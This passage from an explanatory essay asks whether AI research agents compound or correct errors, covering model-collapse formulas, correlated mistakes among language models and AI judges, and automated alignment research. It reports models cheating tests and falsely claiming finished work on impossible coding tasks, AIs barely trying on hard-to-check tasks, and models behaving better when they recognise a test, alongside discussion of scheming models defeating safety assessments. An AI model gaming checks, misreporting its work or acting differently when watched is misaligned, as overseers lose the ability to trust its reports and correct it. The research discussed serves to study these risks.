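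Linear regression makes the difference exact. Suppose the true rule is y = x · w* plus random noise of variance σ², where x is a list of d numbers. A first model estimates w* from T real data points by least squares. It then generates new values of y for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The test error is the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and the true rule. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had shown that when each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations grows in proportion to n:

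E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulate instead, the error is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The formula assumes that T is at least d + 2 and that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. After ten generations, replacing the data each time gives ten times the first model's error, while accumulating it gives about 1.55 times. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/n² as much squared error as the first batch's noise did.

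Even if each new dataset is larger than the last, the error still grows without limit when the data is entirely synthetic, though only as fast as the logarithm of n.

Later work has extended and qualified these results. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) found the same bound for a broader range of statistical models. *Context Collapse* (2026) showed that the contrast holds with probability one in a single run, not only on average over many runs. The share of real data a model needs seems to vary. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors built up when 10% of each generation's data were fresh and real, and moderate deterioration remained at 50%.

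Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse and how soon to expect it. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated how long total collapse takes in a simple model where each generation draws D examples from a set of N equally likely outcomes. The expected number of generations is proportional to D log N. With billions of examples per generation, total collapse in this model takes so long that it poses virtually no threat at present, although rare outcomes disappear much sooner.

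### From noisy data to false claims

These experiments measure how well models reproduce a body of data, not whether a particular scientific claim is true. A model can match its training text well and still repeat the false statements in it. A model's output can also remain fluent as it becomes less accurate. *ForTIFAI* (2025) follows a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling losses through six rounds of retraining. The text stays coherent, but its message soon becomes false. *SynthSentry* (2026) likewise describes fluency and factual accuracy diverging in language models.

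Accumulating data limits the error but doesn't correct it. In the regression, the estimate after n generations is off by the effect of the first batch's noise, plus half the effect of the second batch's, a third of the third's, and so on. The first batch's contribution never shrinks, however many generations follow. Similarly, if the original literature contains a false finding, adding more text that agents have derived from that literature doesn't remove the finding.

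The proof also assumes that each generation's noise is independent of the others. Suppose instead that every generation shifts the estimate in the same direction by the same amount b. The same formula then gives a total shift of

b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which has no upper limit. It is about 2.9b after ten generations and 5.2b after a hundred. That is far better than replacement, which would give 10b and 100b, but the guarantee is gone. A shared blind spot is more like this constant shift than like random noise.

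*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports a related result for mixtures of real data and poor synthetic data. Adding more of the same mixture cannot reduce the error below a level proportional to p²c², where p is the share of synthetic data and c measures how poor they are. When p is 1%, this floor is a ten-thousandth of its level for purely synthetic data of the same quality. A few bad papers would therefore do little harm on average, but the error could still be large on the particular question they address.

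The loss of rare items could make errors harder to expose. Evidence that contradicts an accepted result is often rare, perhaps a single measurement in an obscure paper, and it may be missing from the model-written summaries of a field used to train later models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that using a variety of models can reduce this narrowing.

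Research agents can also correct errors in ways that the simplest of these experiments don't allow. Those experiments feed each generation's output straight into the next, but research agents can discard results that fail a test and make new measurements. A new measurement is fresh data if the agent records it accurately and doesn't throw it out for contradicting its expectations. Jeannot regards such contact with nature as the ultimate check, and worries that automation will put more and more AI systems between the instrument and the conclusion.

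*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) comes closest to the case of agents learning from one another. It analyses networks of models in which some learn from real data and others from each other's output. A model collapses if its training data traces back, through any number of other models, to one with no stable source of information. A model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if its only source is another model that learns from stable data. For an AI-generated finding, a stable source might be a set of laboratory measurements, and agents could build on the finding several steps later without repeating the measurements.

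## The view that it depends on a check outside the AI systems

The networks of models that escaped collapse all had some path back to a stable source of information. The third view extends this idea from training data to findings. On this view, reuse corrects errors where a quick, easy test exposes them, and spreads them where success is a matter of judgement. An agent's false claim that its program sorts a list lasts until somebody runs the program, but a wrong conclusion it draws from many experiments can last as long as readers find it convincing.

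How hard a finding is to check matters as well as how visible its errors are. Making and measuring a catalyst will show if it is useless, but that takes a laboratory, and Google DeepMind thinks the gap between what agents propose and what anyone can validate is widening in most disciplines.

### A field without safe feedback

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) work out this view in detail for one field. They ask what would happen if AI agents took over alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. They grant that iteration corrects mistakes in most domains, because later experiments or the behaviour of real systems reveal them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous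 aether, and gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The 18 years between the experiments and the theory show that a visible failure does not guarantee a quick correction. Iteration works less well in psychology, where it is hard to verify a hypothesis with much confidence.

Alignment is in a worse position than either. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps to research whether the next is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Each assessment therefore builds on the one before it.

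Testing an assessment directly would mean giving the model a chance to do serious harm and seeing what it does. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests or signals inside the network, and judge what these imply. If they judge wrongly, the first visible failure might be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage of the research and consider agents that make unintended mistakes.

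### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Deciding what a research paper implies is an example.

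A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people can tell whether an answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human feedback doesn't fix an agent's mistakes on those tasks, because people approve of some wrong answers.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how much experts agree on one fuzzy task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI system, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers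 still felt strongly confident about after discussion.

The final benchmark kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other experts agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These figures measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would lead to good research. Still, the figures suggest that a second opinion reveals far fewer errors on such a task than a failing program does.

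Individual projects also mix crisp and fuzzy work. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour writes code that either runs or doesn't, but it also decides which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous response and what to put in the report. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides alignment research along similar lines. Much of it looks to Carlsmith like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Other parts are conceptual, and researchers have to rely on "just thinking about it", as in philosophy or futurism, where people have a much weaker record of evaluating work. The third view therefore applies better to single findings than to whole fields.

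Much of the evidence that agents are reliable comes from crisp tasks. *benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as HCAST, a collection of software tasks, include too few fuzzy tasks and so may overestimate what agents can do in long projects. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports his impression that AI systems often seem barely to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. If he is right, agents make more errors on the tasks where other agents are least likely to find them.

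### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

People also make mistakes on fuzzy tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find AI agents' mistakes harder to catch.

Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice but leaves the rest. Agents can also make mistakes a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. The agents may share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more correlated than those of human researchers. They produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and the links between findings become harder to follow. Finally, agents may come to use arguments that people cannot follow at all.

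These are predictions more than measurements, though Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, which made the false claims easy to catch. The results are evidence that agents produce convincing errors, but only weak evidence that such errors escape review.

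The five reasons also do not all apply when the reviewer is another AI agent. An agent can read quickly and might spot a revealing file name that a person would overlook. Optimisation pressure is a problem for AI reviewers only if they miss the same things as people, or if developers also train agents to win the reviewers' approval. Correlated errors, however, are a bigger problem for AI reviewers than for human ones.

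### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

Errors can also arise when each paper is sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But they might all assume the same theory of how AI models behave, such as the theory that an assistant acts out one of the characters it learned from its training text. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers could be undermined at once.

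As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming before anyone sees the papers. A model that isn't scheming always produces the favourable result in each paper, while a scheming model does so half the time. After ten independent papers with favourable results, the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case the results would be favourable whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming after the same ten papers is then about 9%, and further papers that assume the same theory can never bring it below 1 in 11.

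To combine the papers properly, someone has to know what they share. Some links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. Bowkis and colleagues point out that findings can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them are correlated. For example, if two coins are tossed, the result of each toss and whether the two match are three facts, any two of which are independent, but knowing two of them determines the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

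One option is to rely on a few key papers, but then the conclusions depend on the agent that picked them. Another is to repeat the important experiments, and Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times to gain confidence in them. That would weed out flukes, but it wouldn't correct a false assumption shared by every replication.

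### How a flawed metric passes to later work

A shared assumption does even more damage when it is built into a metric. Agents already do research by optimising metrics that people designed. One of these, performance gap recovered, comes from experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after learning from the weak model's answers, it has recovered three quarters of the gap.

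Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing such metrics themselves, with flaws that people are less likely to notice. Any flaw in a metric then affects all the research that optimises against it. For example, an agent might propose a measure of honesty that also rewards hedging. When other agents use it to compare training methods, the methods that make models hedge do well. The resulting papers agree because they all use the same flawed metric. An agent that reads fifty of them will find strong support for the winning methods and nothing that contradicts the metric.

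More searching makes this worse. Suppose each method's score is a real improvement plus a spurious bonus, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the winning score is then spurious. The winner's bonus averages about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean if agents try ten methods, and about 2.3 if they try a thousand. The real improvement grows by the same amount, which makes the flaw harder to suspect because the winning methods do help.

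A different kind of measurement can expose a flaw in automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. One weakness is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers looked inside their models to estimate how much this mattered. For Claude Opus 4.5, they found and removed a training dataset that had made the model much more aware of being tested. More audits of the same kind might not have revealed the problem.

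### An illustrative model of how false results spread

A simple formula shows why the chance of detection matters so much. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose agents use a false result m times. In a share d of those uses, the agent detects the error and stops there. Of the remaining uses, a share f yields a new false result. Each false result then produces, on average,

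R = m(1 − d)f

more. Here d includes agents that notice the error and silently work around it, so it is larger than the d in the earlier formula for repeated use, which also required a record.

False results multiply if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, like infections in an epidemic. If m = 5, f = 0.5 and d = 0.2, four of the five uses miss the error and two of those yield new false results, so R = 2. After five rounds, one false result has led to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 others. If d is 0.7 instead, R is 0.75, and one false result leads to no more than three others on average, however long the process runs. R is exactly 1 when d = 0.6.

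| Uses of each false result (m), with f = 0.5 | R at d = 0.2 | R at d = 0.5 | R at d = 0.7 | Value of d at which R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0.96 |

More reuse therefore requires better detection, whereas in the earlier formula more uses made exposure more likely. The results differ because, in the formula for R, detecting the error protects only the agent that detects it. Suppose instead that agents use the finding one after another, and that the first to detect the error records it where every later user will see it. On average, at most (1 − d)/d agents miss the error before then, so R cannot exceed f(1 − d)/d, however large m is. With f = 0.5, R is then below 1 whenever d is above one third. For 20 uses and d = 0.5, recording the error cuts R from 5 to 0.5.

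The model also treats all errors as equally easy to detect, so a process can look safe on average while some errors multiply. Suppose that for two thirds of false results, agents detect the error in 90% of uses, but for the other third, which fall in a shared blind spot, they detect it in only 10%. The average d is 0.63, just above the threshold for five uses, but the hidden errors have an R of 2.25. If they mostly lead to more errors of the same hidden kind, they will multiply while the visible ones disappear.

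The model also leaves out new errors unrelated to earlier ones, and true results that agents wrongly reject. It counts a trivial mistake the same as a disastrous one. It also counts false results without comparing them to true ones. If each true result led to three more, false results with an R of 2 would grow in number but shrink as a share of the literature. Nobody has measured m, d and f for research agents in general, so the model cannot be used to predict whether errors will spread or die out in real research.

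### Objections from both sides

Those who expect errors to compound can object that the outside check still depends on the AI systems. An instrument may produce the measurement, but an AI agent chooses the sample, writes the analysis code and decides whether a surprising result is a discovery or contamination. A proof checker can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of the transcripts, so people may learn a check's outcome only from an AI system's account of it.

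This weakens the third view without refuting it. A check is useful if it can contradict what the agents expect and they don't explain the contradiction away. Suppose an experiment contradicts a false result 80% of the time, but the agent explains away a quarter of the contradictions. Detection then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the threshold in the example with five uses. If the agent explained away half of them, R would rise above 1 even though the instrument worked perfectly. The third view therefore requires both an outside check and an honest interpretation of its result. A public record of the raw outcome would let others repeat the interpretation.

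Those who expect reuse to expose errors also object that even fuzzy work eventually has practical consequences. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, accepts much of this. A document about company culture is hard to grade, but its effects may show up in profits. An idea for making AI models more capable is also hard to judge, but it eventually either improves benchmark scores or doesn't.

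Griffin answers that the most direct feedback is often the most dangerous. A drug trial is more informative than an experiment in a petri dish, but if the drug fails, the patient may already be dead. An AI trader can practise with virtual money and then with real money, and each step gives more direct feedback at a higher but usually bearable risk. Alignment may have no such intermediate steps, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model.

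Leike is more hopeful about that field. He expects a gradual move to automated researchers, so safeguards can improve along with the models, and he thinks people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does. He also admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Griffin considers it an open question whether models will improve smoothly and whether lessons from today's models will apply to superhuman ones. If both are true, alignment would be closer to an ordinary science than Bowkis and colleagues suggest.

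In less dangerous fields, practical consequences do correct some errors, but the consequences can come late and be hard to trace to their cause. A company that loses money after following twenty AI-generated recommendations still doesn't know which was wrong. With R = 2, if a consequence arrives after five rounds, the archive already contains 62 further false results, and knowing that something went wrong isn't enough to correct them.

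### Four questions that decide between the views

The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could answer:

1. Do different AI systems make the same mistakes? If they do, extra users and reviewers add little, and errors in a shared blind spot can multiply even when average detection is high.
2. Does an agent notice that a result is wrong while using it for some other task? If it usually does, reuse could correct many errors even without an outside check.
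3. Does a proof, a running program or an experiment really provide an outside check? If it does, it can catch an error that every AI system would miss.
4. Does a discovered error reach the work that others have already built on it? If it doesn't, the false results that came from it stay in use.

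## Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

The simplest way to test whether different models make the same mistakes is to give them the same questions and compare their wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with the published results of two multiple-choice leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. They did this because two good models agree most of the time just by being right.

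On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

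Models made the same mistakes more often if they shared a developer or a base architecture. In the Hugging Face data, each of these added about 7 percentage points, other things being equal. More accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is more worrying for research agents, because people who want a reliable agent will probably choose one of the few most accurate models.

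The comparison with chance is a little unfair, because people who write tests choose wrong options that look right, and even two students who had never met might pick the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. The models' wrong answers still match, whatever the reason, but it is less clear that the figures apply to research, where nobody has prepared a tempting wrong answer.

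Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. If one model gives option A a 51% chance and option B 49%, and another model has these the other way round, they choose different answers but hardly differ. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A. They compare it with C, the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options:

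CAPA = (A − C) / (1 − C).

CAPA stands for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It is 0 if the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 if they always agree. For example, if each model assigns the right answer a 70% probability on average and every question has four options, the agreement expected from accuracy alone (C) is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. If the observed agreement (A) is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

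Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both question sets, more accurate models had higher scores on CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Harder questions raised CAPA only slightly, so the trend does not seem to arise because strong models miss only the hardest questions. But CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen by chance, so an especially plausible wrong option can inflate the score.

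### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

If n judges make independent errors, averaging their votes cuts the variance to 1/n of a single judge's. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The panel is then worth as much as a smaller number of independent judges, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

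When the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.2, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred provide about as much as 4.8. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always.

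Newer models are more accurate, but their errors can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Adjusting for how hard each pair of responses was for weaker models barely changed the correlation among the frontier models' errors.

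The same formula applies to repeated answers from one model. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answer each of 24,998 mathematics problems eight times. Simple rule-based programs marked the answers, and sometimes rejected a correct one because it was in an unexpected form. The marking errors within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight samples were worth about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units but 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between problems. The study measured errors in marking a small model's answers, so it provides little evidence about how often strong models share errors of reasoning. It does show that a checker can repeat its own mistakes even if it doesn't use a language model.

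| Study | Errors measured | n | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models judging pairs of sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each, judging responses | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three frontier models judging responses | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Xin | Marking of eight answers from one small model | 8 | 0.53 | 1.7 |

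A panel can have a low effective sample size and still be accurate. The three frontier judges had the lowest in the table, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, more often than any other panel that Hossain and colleagues tested on those items. But each judge adds little to the others, so an agent that gets the same verdict from all three should be only slightly more confident than if it had asked one.

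Majority voting can discard a correct answer that one of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### Errors that no number of uses will expose

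The formula for repeated use assumed that every user has the same chance of exposing an error. Suppose instead that a share s of false results lies in a shared blind spot, where no agent can detect the error, and that each use exposes any other error with probability d. After k uses, the share of errors still unexposed is

s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^k.

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the first stays the same. If 30% of errors are in the blind spot, at least 30% remain after any number of uses, however good the agents are at finding the rest.

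| Uses | Unexposed with no blind spot, d = 0.2 | Unexposed with a 30% blind spot, d = 0.2 | Unexposed with a 30% blind spot, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% | 58% |
| 5 | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| 20 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 30% | 30% |

An average detection rate doesn't show whether AI systems share a blind spot. If 30% of errors are in a shared blind spot and each use exposes any other error with probability d = 0.2, a single use exposes 14% of all errors on average. Treating the uses as independent and applying that average to every error would predict that about 5% of errors survive twenty uses, but 31% actually do. Almost all of those are in the blind spot, so once a finding has passed twenty uses, passing twenty more adds almost no evidence that it is correct.

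Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models are wrong on the same question. If three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, an eighth, or none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 (5.2%), about two and a half times the share expected from the pairwise correlations. On hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63.

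The problems that no model solved were a small share of the total but a large share of the best model's errors. The best model on the mathematics problems missed 54, and 31% of those were problems that no model solved. On the programming problems, the best model missed 11, and no model solved 5 of those.

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared blind spots, because in a large group some model will usually guess right. Chen found no question that every model got wrong among 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. When Chen removed the options and had models answer in their own words, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. So the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used probably understate the blind spots that models would share in research, where an agent has no list of options.

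The counts are small, though, and come from a preprint by one researcher at a company. An error in the answer key, or a marking program that rejects a correct answer in an unusual form, would also make every model appear to have failed. Chen had already replaced a program that misjudged wordy answers. More importantly, a model that cannot find a proof might still spot an invalid step in someone else's. The 31% is a rough guide to the size of a shared blind spot, and for checking finished work it could be much too high or too low.

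### Estimates and research tasks

Research questions often call for a quantity or a method rather than a choice among listed answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each item had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. The models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates would leave most of the error. Errors were not clearly more alike among models from the same family than among other models.

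The evidence from research tasks is more mixed. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing neuroscience datasets, which requires deciding, for example, which trials to include and what an unclear variable means. The agents consistently struggled with a few tasks, but most errors varied from one run to the next. This favours the view that reuse exposes errors, since an agent that repeats an analysis will often not repeat the mistake and so will get a different result.

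*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment in which many human teams had analysed the same data. The agents reached a range of answers, much as people do, and differed largely over the same choices of method. Having agents review one another's papers did not remove the differences. When the agents did converge, they seemed to have imitated example papers rather than been persuaded by reviews. If so, agents that start out fairly independent may become more alike by building on each other's work, and an error in a widely copied paper could spread among them.

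Agents can also share a weakness without making the same mistake. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 attempts at 100 research tasks by eight combinations of model and software. All eight failed in the same main ways, which the study traces to agents not checking what they produce against what they found, though they varied considerably in how often they made things up. Two agents that skip this check could therefore still make different errors, and comparing their results might expose those errors. But an agent that skips the check is also less likely to compare results.

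### When models check other models' work

A model is likely to approve another model's error if it makes the same error. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

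Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge favored models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

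Better models may also make errors that are harder to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge solutions from all 15. The judges saw a solution's reasoning and final answer but not the correct answer. They rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them, and accepted only a slightly larger share of correct ones. Stronger models make fewer errors, so this does not mean that more errors get through overall.

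Using a stronger model as the judge was only a partial remedy. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions. On easy problems extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. In some cases, including when the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. These models are old, so the exact pattern may no longer hold.

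*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a paper at ICML 2026, found that repeated self-refinement, in which a model checks and revises its own work, raised the false discovery rate in every model tested. This rate is the share of claims accepted as valid that are false. The paper also tested pipelines in which agents propose a claim, criticise it and try to refute it. In these pipelines, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and often answered "uncertain", while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, and three quarters of those it accepted were false.

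That is poor support for the idea that agents can correct one another just by following a procedure for criticism. It also shows that models do not all err in the same direction. An overcautious model and a permissive one would often disagree, which could prompt someone to look more closely, but their verdicts would not help much in deciding which model was right.

### Whether the errors can be made less alike

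People share errors too. Scientists in a field read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, and Bowkis and colleagues list human reviewers' shared biases as a source of correlated error in safety assessments. But the available figures suggest that people's errors overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three sentence-judging datasets, or a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, while ρ for the models was between 0.33 and 0.39. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

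Neither comparison is entirely fair to the models. The human forecasting range comes from earlier research on other questions. Kohli's human figure is an estimate from pooled answers, and the majority opinion of the same people defined the right answer. A mistake that most of them made counted as correct, so the test could not detect the errors people shared most widely. These people were also not scientists checking a result in their own field.

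Another reply is that agents could use different prompts, tools and models. Changing the prompt seems to do very little. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' output more random, and the effective sample size stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using different models helps more, at least sometimes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, though together they did better than any single one.

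Mixing strong and weak models produced a larger gain in effective sample size. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, it doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three best frontier models did better on their own. Weak models make different errors partly because they make more of them. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model, and the different models scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. When the models differed in accuracy, a majority vote usually did worse than the best model alone. So variety helps most when the models are about equally good, but strong models' errors overlap most. These experiments varied prompts and models, and they provide no evidence about different tools.

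A checker with the same blind spot as the agent it checks can still catch an error if it has access to new data. Two agents may both wrongly believe that a compound dissolves in water, but either can test this by putting it in water. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that the agent that produces an analysis should also try to break it, by looking for other explanations and designing experiments that would tell them apart. Searching the existing data again is not enough, because an artefact in the data may mislead the agent a second time. The paper proposes this approach but does not measure how many errors such experiments catch.

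Even a weak test would make a large difference if it could detect errors in the blind spot. Suppose new data give each use an independent 10% chance of exposing an error there. In the earlier example with d = 0.2, the share of errors that survive twenty uses then falls from 31% to about 4%. But this works only if the uses bring in different data and the agents don't explain away surprising measurements.

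## Whether an agent notices that a result it builds on is wrong

New data can reveal an error in a shared blind spot, but only if the agent that collects the data draws the right conclusion from them. When an agent builds on a false result, it exposes the error only if five things happen:

1. The new work fails visibly because the earlier result is false.
2. The agent registers the failure.
3. It suspects the earlier result, and not only its own work.
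4. It tests the earlier result.
5. It reports what it found where other users can see it.

In the invented chain about training exercises, the second agent completed all five steps in the version where it corrected finding 1. In the version where it reused the original test, it never got past the first step, because its own model also seemed to improve.

The chance d that one use exposes an error is the product of the chances of these five steps, each given that the earlier ones happened. If every step has an 80% chance, d is about 33%, and if every step has a 50% chance, d is about 3%. One weak step is enough to keep d low. With four steps at 90% and one at 10%, d is about 6.6%. Making the four strong steps certain would raise d only to 10%, but raising the weak step to 50% would raise d to about 33%.

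### What experiments have tested

The most direct experiment would be to plant an error in a published result, ask agents to extend that result, and count how many report the error. A short search found no such experiment, though one may exist. The closest experiments asked people or agents to find or repair faults. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave machine-learning researchers an AI-generated paper with 36 planted errors, to test whether audit agents helped people find them. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) put errors into the code of five published papers, but the altered code didn't run, so an agent could hardly miss the problem. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) planted defects in a scientific toolkit and put it through automatic checks and a code review.

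Extending a result is a different job, and an agent doing it hasn't been told to expect a fault. The evidence about ordinary use comes from studies that each cover only some of the five steps.

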